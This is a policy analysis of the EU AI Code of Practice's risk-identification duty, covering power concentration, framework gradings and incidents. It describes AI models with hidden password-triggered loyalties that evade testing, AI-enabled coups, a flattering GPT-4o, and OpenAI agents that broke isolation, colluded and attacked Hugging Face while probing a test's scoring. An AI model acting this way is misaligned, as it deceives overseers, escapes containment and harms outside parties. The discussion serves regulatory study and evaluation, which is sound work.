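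Structured hazard analysis can begin before there is a model to test. Engineers use several versions of it in fields such as aviation. In one, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a team first decides which losses it wants to prevent and then draws a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, the team asks what would happen if it were not taken, were taken when it shouldn't be, came at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or went on too long.

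In a benefits office where clerks can refuse an unlawful order to cut somebody's payments, a model might take over their work and carry out every order. The office would then lose that safeguard. A team that diagrams the office can find this route to concentrated power without a test result or an incident, and can add a narrow, specific risk to its list of candidates. If the team diagrams only the company's own product, the diagram will leave out the benefits office.

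OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI do not describe an exercise of this kind in their published accounts of risk identification. xAI says it systematically identifies "failure modes", an engineering term for the ways something can go wrong, but does not explain how. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions improved risk taxonomies, new threat modelling for AI agents and a programme on new risks from frontier capabilities. Threat modelling is a related technique, but it usually starts with an attacker, and many diffuse harms do not involve one.

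The Code already contains good material for a hazard analysis. In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos described the Code's taxonomies of capabilities, propensities and affordances as "pretty state-of-the-art". A team could ask how each of the 37 sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 might cause each of the five types of harm in Appendix 1.1. That makes 185 short questions, which a company that trains frontier models could manage.

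### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assesses twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, following work by Campos and colleagues. Each of the 780 judgements includes a score, supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have since published new documents, so the study's scores do not apply to their current texts.

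In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several developers' frameworks with Measure 2.1. It used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the companies' own safety policies, rather than the compliance documents they later published. It also used an xAI framework from August 2025 that the company has since replaced. One heading in the comparison covers the classification of known risks, which a company can do well while still being poor at finding unknown ones.

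*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies did with the Code's safety and security measures. It came out in July 2025, the same month as the final Code, so it could not cover how signatories applied the Code. Campos co-wrote the paper, and the December grading builds on his work, so agreement between the two studies would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

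It is also debatable whether AI companies should be held to the standards of nuclear power or aviation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), scientists have little stable consensus about frontier AI, and the companies' emerging practices often do not match established risk management. A low score could therefore mean that a framework is weak or that the criteria fit AI badly. The comparison with aviation seems fair for the search for unknown risks, because aircraft makers also have to look for failures that have never happened.

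All of these studies assess written commitments, so a company could score well by adopting someone else's text, or score badly despite an excellent but unpublished search for risks.

### How much silence proves

Measure 2.1 applies to each model, but most published frameworks describe a company's approach to all its models. A further risk that arose with one model might therefore appear only in that model's confidential report. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. OpenAI treats these as separate from the Model Report, so its system cards may leave out a candidate risk that it reported to the AI Office.

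OpenAI probably had not adopted a fifth category of systemic risk across its models by May 2026. It calls its framework its public summary for the Code and lists the categories of systemic risk that it "currently addresses", and that list would have been misleading if OpenAI had already adopted a fifth. Google's statement that it keeps looking for new domains is too general to support a similar conclusion, and Mistral's silence on the subject supports none.

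Readers cannot tell from the frameworks how carefully a company searched for other risks. The public documents of a company that analysed forty candidate risks and rejected them all for good reasons could look the same as those of a company that simply copied four headings from the Code.

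## Whether evaluating a model can reveal power concentration and other diffuse harms

A company that lists power concentration as a candidate risk then has to find evidence about it. For cyber offence, its staff can give the model a practice network to attack and count how often it gets in. Power concentration is harder to test for, because who holds power depends on courts, armies, elections and markets as well as software.

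The phrase also covers very different events. A coup can be over in a weekend, while citizens might lose influence over their government across thirty years without anyone being able to say when it happened. This slow loss is a diffuse harm, because it builds up from so many uses, models and firms that nobody can name a single cause. A provider can learn a fair amount about the risk of a coup by evaluating a model, but very little about the risk of a slow loss.

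### Three routes to concentrated power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe the fastest route to power concentration in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone seizing power needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so these people could stop a coup by refusing. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that surpass human experts at tasks such as military strategy, weapons development and hacking.

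Leaders might openly deploy AI that is loyal to them instead of to the law. Somebody might also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it appears neutral but serves, for example, the developer's chief executive. Armies and ministries could buy such a model without knowing about the loyalty.

A developer could also gain control through exclusive access to its best model, without hiding anything in it. Suppose a company's best internal model does the work of 10,000 good engineers and analysts, and customers get a weaker version a year later. During that year, the few people with access could outplan competitors, regulators and perhaps governments. Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as a possible cause of a coup, but it could also give one company lasting dominance of a market and leave governments dependent on that company for work they can no longer do themselves.

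The slowest route doesn't require anyone to plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's participation. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued. Competition would push firms and states to keep replacing people, and people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to resist losing it in another. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, so irreversibility, one of the Code's contributing characteristics, may apply to this route as well as to a coup.

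### What a test of the model can show

A provider could probably identify some of these dangers under Measure 2.1. The Code names the risk as an example and lists a model's release and reach among the sources of risk to consider, so a provider would struggle to argue that the Code limits it to laboratory tests.

Some of the relevant traits can be tested in a laboratory, though. A provider's staff could test whether a model would help with an unlawful seizure of power by writing 200 scenarios in which it is deployed as an assistant in the interior ministry and takes orders from a president who has lost an election. The president might ask for arrest lists, emergency decrees or a plan to replace the judges. The staff would pair each scenario with a similar but lawful request, such as reassigning judges after a court closes. They could then count how often the model helps with the unlawful request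 and how often it wrongly refuses the lawful one. They could also vary who gives the order to check whether the model treats a president, a general and the developer's own chief executive alike.

The staff could then switch off the safeguards and measure how much of the work the model can do. Suppose it completes 70% of the planning tasks to an expert's satisfaction, while the best previous-generation model completes 15%. On the increase reading of "specific to", this would be good evidence that the risk comes from high-impact capabilities, and better evidence than a provider is likely to have for most other risks to society.

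A model could pass this test and still help with a coup, because competent plotters would divide the work. One clerk would ask for the judges' home addresses and another for the police rota, and neither request would look suspicious. The result also applies only to the version the staff tested. A developer's leaders may have access to a version without safeguards, and the public version's refusal rate is weak evidence of what they could do with the unprotected one.

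Hidden loyalties are harder to find. Swapping names in otherwise identical requests may reveal that a model favours one person, but whoever built in the loyalty could make it depend on a password. A random eight-digit password has 100 million possible values, so testers who tried a different one in each of a million prompts would have a 1% chance of finding it. A test that uncovers a loyalty is strong evidence, but a model with a hidden loyalty may pass only because no prompt contained the password. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model.

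When the risk comes from exclusive access to a model, testing can establish that a company's internal model is far better than anything on sale, but not who inside the company may use it, how much computing power they have, or how soon competitors will catch up. The company's own records would contain the first two pieces of information. But the Model Report is normally due only by release, so a developer might use such a model internally for months before the AI Office received the assessment.

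Tests are least informative about gradual disempowerment. They can measure which jobs a model can do, but not whether employers will then replace workers or whether governments will pay less attention to those workers, because these outcomes depend on decisions made outside the test.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that developers and regulators often mistakenly treat safety as a property of the model. In their phishing example, an email that asks someone to open an attachment may be routine or may be an attack. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email may never handle, so the model cannot refuse attackers without also refusing many honest customers. They would therefore put most of the defences outside the model, for example in the software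 that scans emails.

Their argument may apply even more strongly to power concentration. A list of every civil servant who joined the tax office under the last government could be used for a pension reform or a purge. The danger depends on how the government uses the list and whether a court or a newspaper can stop it.

Hacker and colleagues describe a similar problem as "model-institution integration", where governments, banks or police forces build AI into their decisions. Predictive policing software, for instance, can entrench past bias by carrying it into decisions about where to send officers. The same software would do less harm in a police force that checked and corrected its results, so the provider cannot work out the harm from the software alone.

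Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raised this objection in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the Code. It warned that an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" might handle some systemic risks inappropriately. The final text partly meets this criticism. Samwald and colleagues limit the Chapter to models, but say signatories should also consider, as far as they can foresee it, the system around the model, other software that may incorporate it and the computing power available when it runs. This context is mostly technical, so a signatory could describe all of it in detail without mentioning whether a country has independent courts.

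Defenders of model testing can fairly reply that some dangerous traits are in the model itself. A hidden loyalty remains wherever the model is deployed, and a ministry that buys the model can do little to detect it. If the developer removes the loyalty before release, every customer benefits. The phishing example also depends on the model having very little information about its task. A model used in a ministry for months, with access to its correspondence, would have much more information to help it recognise a purge than one that receives a single request for a list.

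Narayanan and Kapoor would not abandon testing either, since they see red teaming as useful for early warning of what adversaries could do with a model. Their argument refutes the view that a clean test result makes a model safe, but it is not a reason for a provider to skip the test. It would also be a weak reason under the Code for leaving concentration of power off the list, since signatories have to consider sources of risk outside the model anyway.

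### An invented case: five providers and ten desks

Diffuse harms can also add up across models, a problem that better tests of any one model would not solve. The figures in this case, including the threshold for significance, are invented.

In a hypothetical country, an unlawful government order must pass across ten desks before it takes effect. The human official at each desk has a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the order, so it has a 10.7% chance of succeeding (0.8¹⁰). Five AI providers then begin selling models that can do the officials' jobs and never refuse an order. Each provider has a fifth of the market and its models run 6% of the desks, so models run 30% in total.

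If models run a share *s* of the desks, the chance that a particular desk lets the order through is 0.8 + 0.2*s*. With *s* at 30%, this is 0.86, and the order succeeds 22.1% of the time, an increase of 11.4 percentage points due to the models. Suppose everybody agrees that an increase of five points or more is significant.

| What the assessor asks | Increase in the order's chance of success | Significant? |
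|---|---|---|
| What would one provider's model add if the other four did not exist? | 1.7 points | No |
| What does one provider's model add to the effect of the other four? | 2.9 points | No |
| What difference does one provider make if its customers would otherwise buy from the other four? | 0 points | No |
| What do all five models add together? | 11.4 points | Yes |

Each provider can ask any of the first three questions in good faith, and whichever it asks, it would conclude that its model has no significant impact and reject the candidate risk. The AI Office would then receive five Model Reports, none of which would list the risk. An assessor of the whole market would ask the last question and find an impact more than twice the threshold.

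The total is also larger than the sum of its parts, which is only 8.6 (five times 1.7, before rounding). Each additional automated desk does more damage when fewer human officials are left to refuse. This is a simple example of a collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual impacts, which Hacker and colleagues include among their criteria for systemic risk.

If two of the providers merged, the new company's model would run 12% of the desks and add 5.5 points to the effect of the other three. The company would then have to treat the impact as significant, although nothing had changed for the public. So the duty would work better in a market with one dominant supplier than in a competitive one, which is rather perverse because the risk concerns concentrated power.

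The same thing can happen over time. A single provider's share of the desks might grow by three points with each new version of its model. If the provider compares each version only with the one before, no release adds more than 1.5 points, but after ten releases the total is the same 11.4.

The definition in Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of "models" in the plural and to a significant impact "due to *their* reach", so a provider could read it as covering the combined effect of all such models. But the plural may be no more than ordinary drafting, and Measure 2.1 refers to risks stemming from "the model". The broad reading would also leave each provider with an awkward decision later about whether to hold back a model because of a risk that would hardly change if its customers went elsewhere.

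If a supervisor measured the total first and then divided it equally among the providers, as financial supervisors can do with banks, each provider's share would be about 2.3 points, but it would count as part of a significant risk that all five would have to address. No provider could measure the total alone, because it doesn't know how many desks the others run.

Model tests would still help the market-wide assessor. If all five models refused unlawful orders as often as the officials, the increase would disappear. If only one provider trained its model to do so, the increase would fall from 11.4 points to 8.5. The assessor would need each model's refusal rate, which a laboratory can measure, and its share of the desks, which can come only from the government's purchasing records or the providers' sales figures.

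The example leaves out that real officials influence one another, so the first refusal might encourage others, and that a government might dismiss anyone who refused. Conventional software doesn't refuse orders either, so a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The strength of that argument would depend on whether the officials' work requires judgement that only the most capable models can replace.

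### When the provider stands to gain

No AI company expects to profit from a chemical attack carried out with its model, but power may become concentrated in the provider itself. The provider's investors also want it to gain market share. Under Measure 2.1, its staff would have to decide whether their employer's success could endanger society.

The conflict is worst for exclusive access and hidden loyalties. The company's leaders are the people best placed to keep a powerful model to themselves or to order engineers to build in a loyalty, and they can also influence what goes into the Model Report. Even an honest risk team might not know that a hidden loyalty existed.

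Self-assessment still has some value. Most employees presumably would not want to help their chief executive seize power, and a leader can dismiss a private worry more easily than a written scenario. Competitors also have an interest in exposing one another. Independent external evaluators would help too, but the Code requires them only for risks that the signatory has already identified. Involving them before the company decides whether to reject a candidate risk would make more sense for this risk than for any other.

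### What existing tests cover

A provider would find few ready-made tests for these harms. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. The benchmarks included MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model whose labels best matched theirs, then labelled the rest.

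On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions related to hallucination and 31.2% to unreliable performance, though a question could count towards more than one category. Only 15 questions in the collection related to power-seeking and resistance to control, and even those concerned a model's own pursuit of power. No question tested whether models collude or conflict with one another, although such interactions are among the more likely ways that models from several firms could together cause harm.

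Prandi and colleagues did not map affordances and other contextual sources of risk, such as the number of users. This is reasonable, because a question with a correct answer cannot measure how many people use a model. But it means that benchmarks cover even less of the Code as a whole than the study's results suggest.

The researchers report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, but only 642 questions concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the others were included because the researchers count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, so a wrong answer about history can count as evidence about manipulation. They also added together the totals for each category, so some questions probably count twice. However, they left out the specialised and often confidential tests that companies run with outside evaluators, so finding no question about self-replication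 in six public benchmarks is poor evidence that nobody tests for it.

Dedicated safety benchmarks come closer to what the Code needs. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, some of which cover power-seeking and flattery. The study describes tests for cyber offence as quite mature, and tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money, which does not measure how a campaign would affect voters.

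Safety benchmarks can directly test a model's harmful tendencies, but they reveal much less about the context and scale of its use, which Vanschoren also considers possible sources of danger. The study, which used the Code's third draft, recommends that policymakers fund new benchmarks in the "key identified" categories and gives the four specified risks as examples. These tests are needed, but if public money went only to them, a provider could still reject power concentration as a systemic risk in five years' time because no test for it existed.

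Developers mostly publish little detail about the social impacts of their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64.

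Part of that gap probably comes from how the study selected its sources. It included academic papers on bias because they evaluate bias, but it included developers' reports because the developers had released a model. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not the quality of the evaluation. The decline over time is harder to explain this way, because developers had already shown that they could report in more detail. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

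Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are not many, but the remark fits the figures. It also suggests that a clear legal duty could change what companies measure, though a duty they can meet by rejecting a candidate risk might not.

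The study left out the concentration of authority because the researchers did not think that evaluating a model on its own could reveal it. The taxonomy it uses separates properties that researchers can assess in a model on its own from effects on people and society, which depend on how people use the model. Trust, inequality and concentrated authority are in the second group. Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the researchers probably knew what signatories have to consider.

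### Matching the evidence to the harm

A signatory that took power concentration seriously would need different evidence for each route to it. The table also includes two other diffuse harms because some of the same data would help assess them.

| Harm | What a model test can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by a small group | Willingness to help, and skill at planning, hacking and persuasion | Which armies, police forces and ministries use the model, and who could stop an unlawful order |
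| Hidden loyalty | Signs of favouritism, but no proof that there is none | Training data, training code and records of who changed them |
| Exclusive access by a developer | How far the internal model is ahead of those on sale | Who may use it, with how much computing power, and how quickly competitors are catching up |
| Gradual loss of influence | Which tasks the model could take over | Employment, tax revenue, public purchasing and how governments respond to citizens |
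| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation | Hours of use, and users' well-being over months or years |
| Loss of variety in what people read and think | How similar the model's answers are to one another | How many people rely on the same few models, and what else they read |

A provider can gather much of the evidence about the risk of a coup itself, by testing the model, checking its own contracts with governments and writing scenarios with people who have studied coups. This evidence would be good enough to decide whether the candidate risk deserves a full assessment, which is all that step (c) requires.

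Gradual disempowerment is nearly the opposite case. A provider's tests would show which tasks the model can do, and its customer data would show who uses it for them, but the harm depends on what happens to wages, taxes and political influence across the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of economic output that comes from AI. Statistical offices could try this, but they would first have to agree on how to separate AI's contribution from that of the people and machines it works with.

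Diffuse harms are even harder to detect when they develop slowly. A provider completes its first assessment before releasing the model, when a harm that takes ten years to develop has not begun. Post-market monitoring can follow a model for as long as people use it, but providers replace their models often, so the records for any one model may cover only a small part of the harm's development. To track a slow harm, the provider would have to ask the same questions about every version and compare the latest answers with the first.

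Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Anthropic's Economic Index already shows how people use Claude at work, but it covers only one company's models. In the invented case, each provider knows that it runs 6% of the desks. If all five reported their share to the AI Office in the same format, an official could add up the shares, and no provider would have to disclose how its model works.

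## What recent incidents show about the criteria

Some harms become visible only once millions of people use a model, so incidents can supply evidence that a provider's own tests cannot. Three developments are relevant to the Code's criteria: the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's chatbot Grok, emotional dependence on chatbots, and an attack on the company Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI's agents.

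An incident can show that a provider could have foreseen a kind of harm, or that the harm fits one of the four specified risks only if that risk is read very broadly. It is weak evidence of how well companies search for risks overall. Companies rarely publicise a danger that they found and removed before release, so the three public cases could be three misses out of three risks or three out of a hundred.

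### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI owns the social media platform X, where Grok has a public account that replies to users. In late December 2025 a new feature let people edit images that others had posted, according to EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content*. Users could ask Grok to undress somebody in a photograph, and the account published the result. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, date the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

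The reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

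CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not examine the prompts or original photographs or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Its totals therefore don't show how many images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the sample supports. But the scale was clearly large. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

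xAI had good reason to expect this. In March 2025, a joint letter published by CDT (2025) quoted an international scientific report that already counted non-consensual intimate images among the "well established" harms of general-purpose AI. Appendix 1.1 of the Code names such images, along with child sexual abuse material, and xAI signed the Safety and Security Chapter. The risk therefore belonged on its list of candidates for any model that could edit photographs. The new feature was another reason to look, because a tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public materially changes how people use a model.

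None of the four specified risks covers the harm. It involves no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control, and the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, concerns distorting people's beliefs or behaviour. xAI could therefore have identified the harm only as a further systemic risk. Its public framework still listed no such risk after the scandal, though xAI may have considered the images in a confidential report and decided they did not pose a systemic risk.

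xAI might also argue that the duty did not yet apply, because models already on the market before August 2025 were given extra time. In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms and their algorithms, leaves open whether Grok counts as a model with systemic risk, but suggests that its reach through X could be decisive. Even if a separate, smaller model drew the pictures, xAI would still have had to consider them when assessing a language model that passed on the requests, because the Code lists access to other AI models as a source of systemic risk.

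It is harder to determine whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports a test of ten websites that offer to undress people in photographs. The testers uploaded an AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's. No site rejected the picture on content grounds, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sites send photographs to a model they label Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download.

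Since people can make such images without Grok, the risk fails the exclusive reading of "specific to". It probably fails the increase reading too. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York Times that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. Distribution and integration are forms of reach. Ease of use is closer to a capability, because Grok's users needed only a few words of ordinary language, but the websites' menus are almost as easy to use. A signatory could therefore follow Measure 2.1 in good faith, list a risk that the Code names, and still reject it at step (c).

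### The response to Grok and the Omnibus ban

On 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, and the following week it announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app or website. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, also noted that X had announced no changes to the features of the model itself. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

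Some of the damage was also hard to undo. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct URL.

Authorities mostly acted under laws other than the AI Act, whose Article 55 the AI Office could not yet enforce. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into, among other things, whether X had assessed Grok's features before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry, and Canada's privacy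 commissioner concluded that the Grok deepfakes broke Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

The scandal prompted the EU to consider a ban, European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* reported, and the Digital Omnibus added one to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. According to a legal update on Mondaq, companies may not market a system for making such content or market one without reasonable measures to prevent it, and nobody deploying a system may use it to make such content. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban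 on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

This ban does not depend on how advanced a model is, so it covers a website running on a free model as well as Grok. But on the day it took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited sites in Germany and Italy, and the ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta the same day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

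Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. Her case is strong for Grok on X, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risk. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that this law does not help with apps outside its scope, and that the AI Act had set no hard limits on creating such images. Legislators closed that gap in under a year without having to decide whether the risk was systemic.

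### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Harm to users' mental health has no comparable starting date. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already lonely or suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help.

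Anthropic reported in June 2025 that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of conversations with Claude, and companionship or roleplay in fewer than 0.5%. Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users, so their figures can't show which company's customers are more dependent.

The results of controlled studies are mixed. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use or include a group without the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. In separate experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, at least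 in the short term.

The evidence is better for flattery, one possible cause of dependence. In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared flattering AI responses with more critical ones. People who received the flattering responses became less willing to repair an interpersonal conflict, but they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This shows how dependence could form, though the study did not follow people long enough to observe it.

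Court cases add detail about incidents but little certainty about their causes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In an earlier case, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not determine what caused his death.

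Providers could have put this risk on their lists from the day the Code appeared, because Appendix 1.1 names public mental health. OpenAI had already had a warning in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that its new training signals had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It also acknowledged concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, but its May 2026 framework does not classify this harm as systemic.

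A signatory might try to classify the harm as harmful manipulation, which covers persuasion over many turns of conversation. That category would fit a chatbot that a company designed to keep lonely people talking longer. It fits GPT-4o badly because it requires a "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and a model can learn to flatter from users' ratings without anybody planning it. A signatory that relied on this category would also miss people who grow dependent on a chatbot that is merely patient and always available.

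Specificity is uncertain here too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Their attachment evidently did not depend on having the most advanced model, but later models could still be harder to give up. To apply the increase reading, a provider would have to compare dependence on different models over months, which cannot be done with the published usage figures.

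The most direct legal responses have come from the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection authority, demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots in September 2025. California then passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In the EU, the AI Act already prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, as Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University told EUobserver. This prohibition might cover a product that exploited lonely teenagers, but it would be much harder to apply to ordinary dependence among adults.

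### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human oversight. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

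METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal its answers.

The attack fits two of the specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence, fairly well. It involved some loss of control because OpenAI had not directed its agents to attack a real company. No person seems to have intended the attack, but cyber offence need not involve a human attacker. The Code's description of that risk mentions "malicious actors" after the word "includes", and the Code's glossary treats what follows "including" as a minimum rather than a complete list.

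The descriptions less clearly cover a group of agents. The description of loss of control refers to "a model", but many agents can be copies of one model. The Code also lists collusion with other AI systems, and interactions between them, as sources of systemic risk. Collusion can therefore cause loss of control without being a separate category of harm.

The group still matters for how a company assesses the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an isolated agent has a 0.1% chance of starting a forbidden attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, there is about a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, but the average number that do is only 1.2. If the agents can communicate, one that starts an attack may recruit hundreds of others. A company that tested each agent alone could measure the 0.1% accurately and learn nothing about the recruitment. To assess that, it would need scenarios and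 tests with many agents interacting, even though the name of the risk stayed the same.

Other harms from groups of agents do not fit the four named risks. If a thousand landlords used agents from five providers to set rents, the agents could learn that none of them gains by undercutting the others, and rents would rise across the city. Every landlord could still switch off their agent, nobody would have hacked anything, and no agent would have deceived a tenant. A signatory would have to list this risk separately, perhaps under economic security, and no single provider's model would account for the whole effect.

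Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulation built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise when companies deploy agents. They also describe a "many hands" problem, where so many developers and users share responsibility that provider disclosures cannot establish who should act. The rent example has this problem, but the attack on Hugging Face mostly does not, because one company developed the agents and ran the test. The attack is therefore an easy case for the Code, and classifying it successfully would not prove that the Code can handle agents from many firms.

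Better risk identification would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI had already listed loss of control and cyber offence as risks, and the agents were undergoing the kind of test that helps a company assess those risks. The failure was in containing and monitoring the test. A broader search for risks could have added a scenario in which the agents cooperate, which Measure 2.2 allows but does not specifically require.

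After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Other signatories with similar models must take the attack into account when they next compile their lists of candidate risks, even if they never run 1,200 agents together.

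### How the contributing characteristics apply

The six contributing characteristics apply to these cases very unevenly:

| Characteristic | Grok images | Emotional dependence | Attack by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Weakly: much cheaper tools can do the same | Unclear: users also became attached to an older model | Yes: it took skill at hacking and cooperation |
| Reach-dependent | Yes: X supplied the users and the audience | Yes: a tiny share of users is over a million people | No: it happened during a test |
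| High velocity | Yes: millions of images in nine days | Mostly no: it can build up over months | Yes: it lasted three days |
| Compounding or cascading | Partly: other people can copy and repost the images | Unclear | Potentially: many firms use models hosted by Hugging Face |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes: copies outlast the original post | Partly: a death is final, but dependence may not be | Depends on what the agents took or changed |
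| Asymmetric impact | Yes: one company released one feature | Partly: one update can affect every user, but the harm arises in separate conversations | Yes: one test affected an outside company |

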